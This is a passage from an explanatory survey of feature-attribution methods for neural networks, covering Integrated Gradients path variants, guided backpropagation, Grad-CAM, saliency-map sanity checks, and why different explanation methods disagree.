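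*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) orders the path by patterns instead of pixels. It uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between the image and the baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The path introduces the largest patterns first. These usually contain outlines and strong contrasts, while the smallest contain texture and noise.

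The table shows their results for three networks on ImageNet photographs. They used the previous section's test of adding and removing the top-ranked pixels and subtracted the removal score from the addition score, so higher numbers are better.

| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from black | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| From blurred to sharp | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
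| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path took 1.21 seconds per image, 16% more than the straight line. Its lead over the blurred path was much smaller than over the straight line, and on pictures of pets the blurred path did better for one of the three networks. In a small trial on text, the method did not match ordinary Integrated Gradients, and came close only when the patterns entered almost together. This is unsurprising, because the order of the patterns reflects the structure of natural images. The paper notes that its mathematical argument for the path does not prove that the attributions are faithful to the network.

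*Causal Integrated Gradients* addresses a different weakness of the straight line: it moves each feature independently of the others. In real data, a change in education usually brings a change in income, so the method follows a path based on a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. Completeness still holds, but Symmetry, Linearity and Implementation Invariance hold only under conditions on the graph and on the model that estimates the causal effects.

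A method can also keep the same path but give some parts of it more weight than others, for example to play down a noisy stretch. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that this generally breaks completeness. If we count only the second half of the path for x₁x₂, each feature gets 1.125 and the total is 2.25 instead of 3.

Another option is to record how much the output changes at each step and divide that change among the features by a formula. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods this way. Integrated Gradients divides each change in proportion to a feature's slope times its movement. Another method, IDGI, divides it in proportion to the squared slope. For x₁x₂ at (1, 3), the slopes are always in the ratio 3 to 1, so IDGI gives x₁ 2.7 and x₂ 0.3.

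The IDGI result is also complete, as is any division whose shares add up to one. Giving every feature an equal share would be complete, even though it would credit features that the network ignores. Completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic but weak evidence that the right features got the credit. A later section covers proofs that complete methods can mislead.

### Backward rules as a game

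There are now many rules for passing a score backwards, and it is often unclear how they are related. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes several of them as a game in which two players move from the output towards the input. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. If both play optimally, the input gradient for each feature equals the difference between the amounts of weight that reach it on each player's turn.

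In a second version of the game, the players also choose the route, with some randomness. This version reproduces the αβ-rule, a form of LRP that multiplies the positive contributions to a unit by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. The proofs cover ReLU networks. For transformers, the researchers treat the attention proportions as fixed. They note that other games could describe the same network, so the theory does not show that any of these rules is the right one.

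This is useful in practice because changing the game produces new rules. With less randomness, for example, the players concentrate on the strongest routes. On a vision transformer, a tuned version scored 0.711 for the share of attribution that falls on the object, compared with 0.644 for the best earlier method and 0.509 for the unmodified αβ-rule. The gain over the best earlier method was similar on VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613) and very small on ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711).

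But the tuned version did worse when the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how much of the score remained. It scored 7.48 on the transformer, or 6.78 with settings chosen for this test. A version of LRP designed for transformers scored 6.43 (lower is better). The tuned version's maps also changed more when the researchers slightly altered the image. According to the paper, concentrating on the strongest routes can remove evidence outside the object that the network did use, such as the leaf under the cabbage butterfly.

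## Where in the input did the network find its evidence?

An exact list of contributions can still be hard to read, because a photograph has thousands of them, and positive and negative ones often lie side by side. A doctor who checks a network's reading of a scan usually just wants a picture of the area that supports the diagnosis. Several popular methods produce such pictures, but some of the sharpest pictures depend very little on the diagnosis.

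### Three ways back through a ReLU

Image networks are often convolutional. Their layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a method called DeconvNet to show which part of an image activates a given unit. DeconvNet sets the other units in that layer to zero and sends the remaining value back towards the pixels. At each layer, it returns values to the positions from which max-pooling took them, replaces negative values with zero, and applies the filters in reverse.

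Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, explain that DeconvNet differs from backpropagation mainly at the ReLU. Backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's forward input was positive. DeconvNet passes the signal only if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward input. Their method, guided backpropagation, requires both to be positive. The table applies the three rules to four units.

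| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Signal from the layer above | 5 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Passed on by the true gradient | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Passed on by DeconvNet | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off, so a small change in its input would not affect the score, but DeconvNet passes its signal anyway. Unit 3 was on and lowered the score, and guided backpropagation deletes this evidence against the class. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither method computes a true gradient. We therefore can't use the maps to predict the effect of a small change, and their values don't add up to the score. Guided backpropagation still became popular because it produces much cleaner pictures than the raw gradient.

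Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures of what activates units by sliding a grey square over the input photograph. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label changed to "tennis ball" because a ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A picture of what activates a strong unit may therefore not show what the decision depends on.

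### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, using the highest-scoring class and randomly chosen classes. The raw gradient maps differed greatly from class to class. The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, so they couldn't show why the network chose one class over another.

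To explain this, the researchers analysed a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Take a small patch of the image, y, and many random filters, w. A filter is on if w·y is positive, which means that it resembles the patch at least slightly. If we average the filters and count those that are off as zero, their differences cancel out and the resemblance remains:

average filter ≈ (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖

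Here c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of y. The average filter is a scaled copy of the patch. Guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter by a signal from the layer above and keeps only the positive signals, so the filters add up to the patch. Over all patches, this approximately redraws the image, whichever class we started from. The true gradient also includes the negative signals, which cancel the positive ones, so the map looks like noise.

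DeconvNet ignores which filters are on, so it also produces noise in this simple network. With max-pooling, it too redraws the image, because the maximum in each block usually comes from a unit that is on. The small patch size also matters. In one experiment, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better picture than a network with 70,000 hidden units that each received the whole image.

Training changes which image patches appear in the maps. With random weights in VGG-16, a standard image network, both methods reproduced every detail of the cat, while with trained weights much of the background disappeared. But when Nie and colleagues kept only the trained convolutional layers and randomised the later ones, which combine the evidence into class scores, the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. The map therefore depends on the trained filters but hardly on the decision.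 A tiny adversarial perturbation that changed the network's answer from "panda" to "busby", a tall fur hat, also changed the raw gradient map a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a related proof for backward rules that multiply by matrices without negative entries, as some versions of LRP do. With more layers, the product of the matrices approaches rank one, so every starting signal leads to the same pattern. For example, suppose each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b), and the signal starts as (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat". After three layers the signals are (13, 8) and (8, 5). Their ratios are 1.63 and 1.60, so the two maps differ in brightness but show almost the same pattern. The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose matrices can have negative entries, but *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified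 BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from milder assumptions that do.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, where the filters respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in that layer's feature maps. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives one weight αₖ per map. It then multiplies each feature map Aₖ by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative values with zero:

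heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + … + αₙAₙ)

Finally, it enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image.

Suppose there are two feature maps of 2 by 2 values. The first has the rows (4, 0) and (1, 0), and the second has (0, 2) and (1, 3). If the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum has the rows (2, −0.5) and (0.25, −0.75). Replacing the negative values with zero gives (2, 0) and (0.25, 0), so the evidence for "dog" lies mostly at the top left. If the weights for "cat" are −0.25 and 0.5, the same steps give (0, 1) and (0.25, 1.5), so the evidence for "cat" lies mostly on the right.

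In the example, Grad-CAM separates the classes because it weights the same feature maps differently for each class, and a pattern that counts against the dog lowers the dog's heatmap. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals before they can have this effect.

The drawback is the heatmap's low resolution. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has maps of 14 by 14 values, so 196 numbers cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The heatmap can locate a cat, but it can't show whether the stripes or the ears made the network choose "tiger cat". Its smooth edges come from the enlargement and contain no extra information. A unit can also respond to pixels well outside the square that the enlarged map assigns to it.

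Averaging the gradients loses information as well, because a pattern may support the class in one place and count against it in another. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), avoids this by requiring a particular kind of network. The network must average each feature map and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages:

score = Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aₖ) = average over positions of (Σₖ wₖAₖ)

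The expression in the last bracket is the CAM heatmap, whose average equals the score. In these networks the gradient is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero.

To use CAM on VGG-16, researchers had to replace its last layers and retrain it, which raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM works on the original network. Grad-CAM's error was 56.5% on a test that requires both the right class and a box around the object, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues.

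Selvaraju and colleagues also used the heatmaps to find a fault in a network they had trained on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. The network was right in only 82% of cases on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training pictures, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps showed only which parts of a picture the network relied on, so the researchers had to infer that it was using gender.

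Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap even for a class to which the network gives almost no probability. For one adversarially altered photograph, the network gave "airliner" a probability of over 99.99% and "boxer" practically zero, but the heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The Grad-CAM paper presents this as robustness. It also means that a bright area doesn't show how much probability the network gave the class.

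Guided Grad-CAM recovers the fine detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation map. In one study, 43 participants looked at maps and chose which of two objects each map was meant to highlight. They were right in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44% with guided backpropagation, which is no better than guessing. But the fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation, so a cat's stripes can appear in the picture because they are edges in the right area, whether or not the network used them.

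### What happens when the network forgets

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, erasing what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones. In the main version, the researchers randomised one block of layers after another, starting at the output, until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomised only a single layer. The second test keeps the images but shuffles their labels, then trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. For both tests, the researchers used rank correlations and measures of visual similarity to compare the new maps with those of the properly trained network. They used a large ImageNet network and smaller networks for digits and clothing.

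The raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights, even with no trained layers left. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit, so a person could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. For example, suppose the input is (0, 0, 5, 1), and the gradient is (2, −1, 1, −2) before randomisation and (−1, 3, −2, 1) after it. The products are (0, 0, 5, −2) and (0, 0, −10, 1). Ranked by absolute size, the features have the same order both times, but ranked with their signs, the order is reversed.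 The picture looks similar because multiplying by the input preserves much of the input's shape, especially for digits on a black background, where pixels with a value of zero stay at zero whatever the gradient is.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. The maps and the edge detector's output looked very similar, and maps from guided backpropagation and its variants came closest. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map may take it as confirmation that the network recognised the bird, but the edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

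### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same because the trained and random networks respond to the same part of the image. In a picture of a single digit on an empty background, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and even a random network may respond mainly to it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a certain group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. On such tasks, it passed the test and did as well as the raw gradient.

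This result is compatible with the theory that guided backpropagation merely redraws the image, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, and training on a special task can teach the convolutional filters to ignore irrelevant objects. Nie and colleagues compared different classes in the same network. Guided backpropagation can therefore reveal something about what a network has learned to filter out without explaining why it chose "dog" over "cat".

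Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object more broadly to the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on that test, but they clearly beat the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blur the highest-ranked regions and measure the effect on the prediction. Most of the team had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the question, but others can check their arguments.

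The test favors noise because two unrelated maps have a very low similarity score. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do extremely well, and noisy gradients benefit from the same effect.

Randomising from the output downwards also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit with random weights has two equally large groups of inputs, and every value in one group is ten times as large as every value in the other. By the paper's formula, when the stronger group contributes positively, the weaker group contributes more only about 3% of the time. In residual networks, shortcuts carry signals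 around a randomised layer, so the class scores may change little, in which case the explanation shouldn't change much either.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They also concede that their own comparison is an imperfect standard because blurring produces unnatural images.

The results of sanity checks also depend on the choice of measure and data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text. A method can also be designed to pass the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) lets the classes compete for each pixel, which was enough for gradient times input and LRP to pass. The paper says only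 that this "possibly" improves the maps.

### Revised tests and current practice

Later versions of the test address some of these problems. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images, uses one that randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. A map of pure noise should score low, because it is already complex before randomisation. But guided backpropagation might score well, since its maps of a random network contain more of the image than its maps of a trained one. The study also uses the Random Logit test, which compares the maps for two classes in the same network. This is closer to what a user wants to know when asking for the evidence for one class.

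Researchers still used randomisation in 2025 and 2026, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts, compares the maps with those of a random network and, as a useful control, with the input. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both did well there, including for forecasts of Hurricane Laura.

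*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. After the researchers randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, the maps from SplitLRP, a new method, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps, which suggests that the maps had not changed. Their structural similarity to the originals, however, was only about 0.5. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the measure, and researchers have not agreed on which to use.

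### Location maps for vision transformers

Grad-CAM relies on the assumption that a position in a late layer corresponds to the same position in the image. This assumption is less reliable for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Attention mixes information from distant patches even in the early layers, so a token in a late layer may contain evidence from the other side of the image.

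One remedy is to trace the evidence back to the input. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) does this with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. AttnLRP gives each token a list of numbers, and the square root of the sum of their squares sets the token's brightness. The resulting map is readable, but evidence for and evidence against look the same because brightness is never negative.

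Designers can also build transformers whose evidence is easier to locate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, which produces a map over image patches. The maps changed strongly when the researchers randomised HiT's layers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent gain from using a larger network.

A third approach needs no access to the network's interior. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide the image into 64 regions and run the model on copies that show only some of them. A greedy search starts with no regions visible and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. Ranking all 64 regions this way takes about 2,000 runs. Their method, TRACE, instead looks for a good set of a fixed size. It tries random sets,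 keeps those with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be chosen in the next round.

The researchers applied TRACE to CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, and to two language models that answer questions about pictures. In a set of cases where the language models had given wrong answers about what was in a picture, a single TRACE mask corrected 94% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. This is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because the researchers changed the image and saw the answer change.

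The search is not guaranteed to find the best set, and several sets may each be enough to produce the same answer. Gu and colleagues also report the best results so far on tests that reveal or hide regions in order of importance. Some of that lead arises because the search maximises nearly the same quantity that those tests measure.

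## Can one explanation meet all these goals?

A heatmap can show which area of a scan supports a diagnosis, but not how a small change to the scan would affect the diagnosis or how much each pixel added to the score. The table compares these three goals. Its last row is important because people easily read a zero as "irrelevant".

| | Sensitivity | Contribution | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the output react to a small change in this feature? | How much of the difference from the baseline output is due to this feature? | Which part of the image supports this class? |
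| Quantity | Slope of the output at the input | Share of the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | Weighted sum of late feature maps, or a modified backward signal |
| Methods | Input gradient, saliency maps, SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation |
| Meaning of a zero | A tiny change has no effect, but a large one may | The feature equals its baseline value, has no effect, or has effects that cancel out | The method found no support there, or more evidence against the class than for it |

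A feature that the network ignores gets a zero under the first two goals, but so can a feature that decides the prediction.

### Where to invest and where the money came from

Ancona and colleagues distinguished sensitivity from contribution in 2017. They called them "local" and "global" attribution, which is confusing because both explain a single prediction. Their investment example has slopes of 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. An investor deciding where to put her next dollar needs these slopes, which favour x₂. To find out where her $115,000 came from, she needs the contributions, and x₁ supplied most of it. The slopes and contributions rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

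According to the paper, the two kinds of attribution converge only for linear models. Even then the numbers differ, as the example shows, but each contribution is just the slope times the distance from the baseline. In other models even the signs can differ, as they do for x₂ at the input (3, 2) in the toy network with two hidden units.

Even if we only want contributions, one list of numbers can't describe everything. Ideally, the contributions of any group of features would add up to the drop in the score when we set that group to its baseline. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n, where n is the size of the group. When the group contains all the features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness.

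In the toy network at (3, 2), the contributions must be 17 and −1 to match the effect of removing each feature alone, but removing both lowers the score by 17, not their sum of 16, so no two numbers fit all three removals. The paper proves that the methods it compares, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, have the property for every group size only if the model behaves linearly. In one experiment on handwritten digits, removing pixels one at a time best identified the few most influential pixels. After about 20 removals, removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect on the score.

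A feature can also be important because it is necessary for an output or because it is sufficient for it. When both inputs to max(x₁, x₂) are 1, each is sufficient for an output of 1, so neither is necessary. In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) tested how well explanation methods find each kind of feature in 9,600 photographs. They removed the top-ranked pixels from the image to test necessity and added them to a blank image to test sufficiency. DeepLIFT was relatively good at finding necessary pixels and Grad-CAM at finding sufficient ones, but no method was best at both. If a network that detects stop signs treats the pole as necessary, it will miss signs without poles, which is more dangerous than mistaking a bare pole for a sign, as it would if the pole were sufficient.

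### Why a saliency map cannot do both

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) turned the goals of sensitivity and contribution into minimal requirements for a saliency map with one number per feature. They proved that no such map can in general satisfy both requirements for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks.

For sensitivity, they require "weak dependence". Within an activation region, the network computes a fixed formula, w·x + b, so the map should depend only on w and b. The input gradient meets this requirement because it equals w.

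For contribution, they require a looser form of completeness. The attributions need not add up to the change in output, as long as some function φ, the same for all networks and inputs, can recover the output from the map S(x) and the input:

φ(S(x), x) = f(x)

In a second, looser version, some function φ recovers f(x) − f(x₀) from the input x, the baseline x₀ and the attribution maps of both. Adding up the attributions is one possible φ, so a proof that rules out this version also rules out the usual one, in which the attributions must sum to f(x) − f(x₀).

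The proof works by counting. With d features, the formula in a region has d weights and one constant, or d + 1 numbers. Weak dependence means these numbers alone determine the map, which has only d entries. Two different formulas must therefore produce the same map. Given the same map and input, φ returns the same output. But two different linear formulas can't agree throughout a region, so φ must be wrong for at least one of them.

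A model with one feature shows this. If the map shows the slope, then 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have the map 2, and we can't tell whether the output at x = 3 is 7 or 11. If the map shows the slope plus the constant, then 2x + 1 and x + 2 both have the map 3, although their outputs at x = 3 are 7 and 5.

A baseline usually doesn't help. The two maps together have 2d entries, but we need the weights in both regions and the difference between the two constants, which is 2d + 1 numbers. The exceptions are when the network has no biases, so all the constants are zero, and when the input and the baseline lie in the same region, so the constants cancel.

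The counting argument has a small gap, because we could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. Nobody could read such a map, and its values would jump when the weights changed slightly. Requiring the map to change continuously with the weights and the constant rules out this packing, so the result then holds.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. In the toy network, the inputs (3, 2), (6, 4) and (9, 6) all lie in the region where the score is 11x₁ + 2x₂ − 20. The slope for x₂ is 2 at all three inputs, but the contributions of x₂ are −4, 0 and 4. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example and call the attributions counter-intuitive. They are still reasonable as contributions, because x₂ lowers the score early on the path from zero, and this stretch is a smaller share of the path when the input is further away.

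### Giving the biases their own terms

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by adding terms for the biases. In a ReLU network, the output is exactly

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient times input, and the second is gradient times bias, taken over every bias in the network. In the toy network at (3, 2), the first sum is 37. Only h₂ has a bias, −4, and the score rises by 5 for each unit increase in that bias, so the second sum is 5 × (−4) = −20. The two sums add up to the score, 17.

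The full-gradient representation consists of the input gradient and these bias terms. Both stay fixed within a region, and together with the input they give the exact output, so the representation meets both requirements. It can do so because it has more entries than a saliency map. For the credit-risk network with 35 features, it would have 35 slopes and 161 bias terms.

The full-gradient representation doesn't fully satisfy someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope is zero, and the full gradient credits the whole output to the leading constant 1. Srinivas and Fleuret consider it an advantage that the method needs no baseline, but a user who asks how much raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output still sees a zero for x. The representation recovers the output without dividing it among the features, which their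 loose definition of completeness allows.

Each bias in a convolutional layer acts at many positions, so its terms form a map. To draw a picture, their FullGrad method takes absolute values, rescales these maps to a common size and range, and adds them to a map of gradient times input. The final picture again has one number per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it too, as the researchers acknowledge. The best way to combine the maps also depended on the task. Absolute values worked well for ranking the pixels of photographs, but keeping the signs worked much better for turning eights into threes by deleting pixels.

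### The same network with shifted inputs

Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that critics have often judged a method by the wrong goal. Shrikumar and colleagues criticised gradients for giving saturated features no credit, although only contribution methods can be expected to credit them. Conversely, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues criticised contribution methods in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017) because the methods' maps could change while the network's sensitivity stayed the same.

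Kindermans and colleagues add a constant m to every input and build a second network that cancels the shift. If a first-layer unit in the original network computes w·x + b, the second network uses the bias b − w·m instead. On the shifted input, its unit computes w·(x + m) + b − w·m, which equals w·x + b. The later layers are unchanged, so both networks have the same output and input gradient. They argue that the explanation should also stay the same, and call this requirement input invariance.

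The table applies the test to the toy network, with a shift of −1 for both features.

| | Original network at (3, 2) | Second network at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 17 | 17 |
| Input gradient | (11, 2) | (11, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (33, 4) | (22, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (21, −4) | (15.3, −1.3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted to (−1, −1) | – | (21, −4) |

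The experiment's first network read handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy, using pixel values from 0 to 1. The second network's pixel values ran from −1 to 0. The raw gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different ones. Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline also gave identical maps, because the researchers set "black" to the lowest pixel value after the shift, −1. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method whose maps it averaged did.

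They then used a checkerboard image as the shift, so different pixels moved by different amounts. A uniformly black baseline no longer matched, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps from Integrated Gradients. Finally, they designed a shift to produce a chosen explanation. To make gradient times input show a picture s for a digit x, they solved (x + m) × gradient = s for the shift m. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. When s was a drawing of a cat, a cat appeared in the explanation of the digit.

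The natural reply is that the baseline should shift with the input. A vector of zeros represents a black image in the first network but a white one in the second, so Integrated Gradients compared the digit with a different image in each case. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, calls the comparison unfair for this reason. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the input, the map stayed the same, as in the last row of the table. Lundstrom and colleagues have a more general axiom that attributions should not depend on the units or zero point of the measurements.

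Tan also reports that the map still changed when pixels shifted by different amounts, even with a matching baseline. The formula for Integrated Gradients does not explain this, because if the biases cancel the shift exactly, the distances from the baseline and the slopes along the path stay the same. The change therefore probably comes from the set-up of the experiment.

The reply defends Integrated Gradients, but not the use of zeros as a baseline without checking what they represent. Software often rescales images before the network receives them, so a zero may represent average grey instead of black. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that suitable normalisation would have prevented many of the failures in their tests, but they don't consider it a general solution because other transformations could cause new failures.

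### How often methods disagree

The different goals also affect everyday work, because data scientists often run several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. When comparing explanations, the data scientists looked mainly at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the features' numerical scores could not be compared across methods.

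The researchers turned these criteria into six measures of agreement, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on four data sets. One network used seven features of criminal defendants to predict whether COMPAS would rate them as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, their feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants.

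The pattern largely matches the difference between sensitivity and contribution. The raw gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement across the two groups was poor. Even the signs can differ without either method being wrong, because a feature with a positive slope can have a negative contribution if its value is below its baseline.

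But the goals don't explain all the disagreement. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words, and Integrated Gradients agreed less with LIME and KernelSHAP than with the raw gradient. Feature size also mattered. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

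In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of cases, they mostly or completely disagreed that the explanations matched. Asked which they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether the model uses something unexpected.

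*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain more generally why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods, including all six in the study by Krishna and colleagues, fit a linear model to the network around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether they match the network's outputs or its slopes.

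SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches the network's slopes. As the noise shrinks to zero, the result becomes the raw gradient. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, while gradient times input uses factors close to 1. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which removes features one at a time, switch features on and off and match the network's outputs. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and FullGrad don't fit this framework.

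For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the raw gradient is 6. If we multiply the input by a factor t, the output becomes 9t², whose slope with respect to t is 18t. Integrated Gradients gives 9, the average of this slope over factors from 0 to 1 and the constant that best matches it over that range. Gradient times input gives 18, the best match for factors close to 1. The three numbers differ because each fits the function over a different set of inputs.

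Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If no linear model fits the network everywhere, then any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in another. Its largest error there is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. The theorem rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but the inaccurate neighbourhood may be far from the input the user cares about. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that common local explanations provide no new information about a function unless we can assume that it is simple or robust.

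The choice of neighbourhood also affects which method performs best in a test. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked least important. The less the prediction changed, the better the method had identified unimportant features. When they set the features to zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When they added random noise instead, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad were best.

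To choose a method, they propose that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. For continuous data, this favours the raw gradient and SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients, which returns each weight multiplied by its input value. But this principle assumes that the user wants sensitivity. The investor who asks where her $115,000 came from needs the products, so the recommended methods would be wrong for her.

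### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey conclude in their July 2026 survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They therefore propose that studies report five choices, where they apply:

- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The reference is the baseline, or the set of baselines, for the comparison.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input.
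- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs the method uses.
- The conservation rule determines what quantity the method passes back through the network.

These choices are part of a ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey present as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The checklist also covers whether the explanation is for a score or a probability, what counts as a feature, whether the picture shows signs or absolute values, which axioms the method satisfies, the number of samples, and the results of sanity checks.

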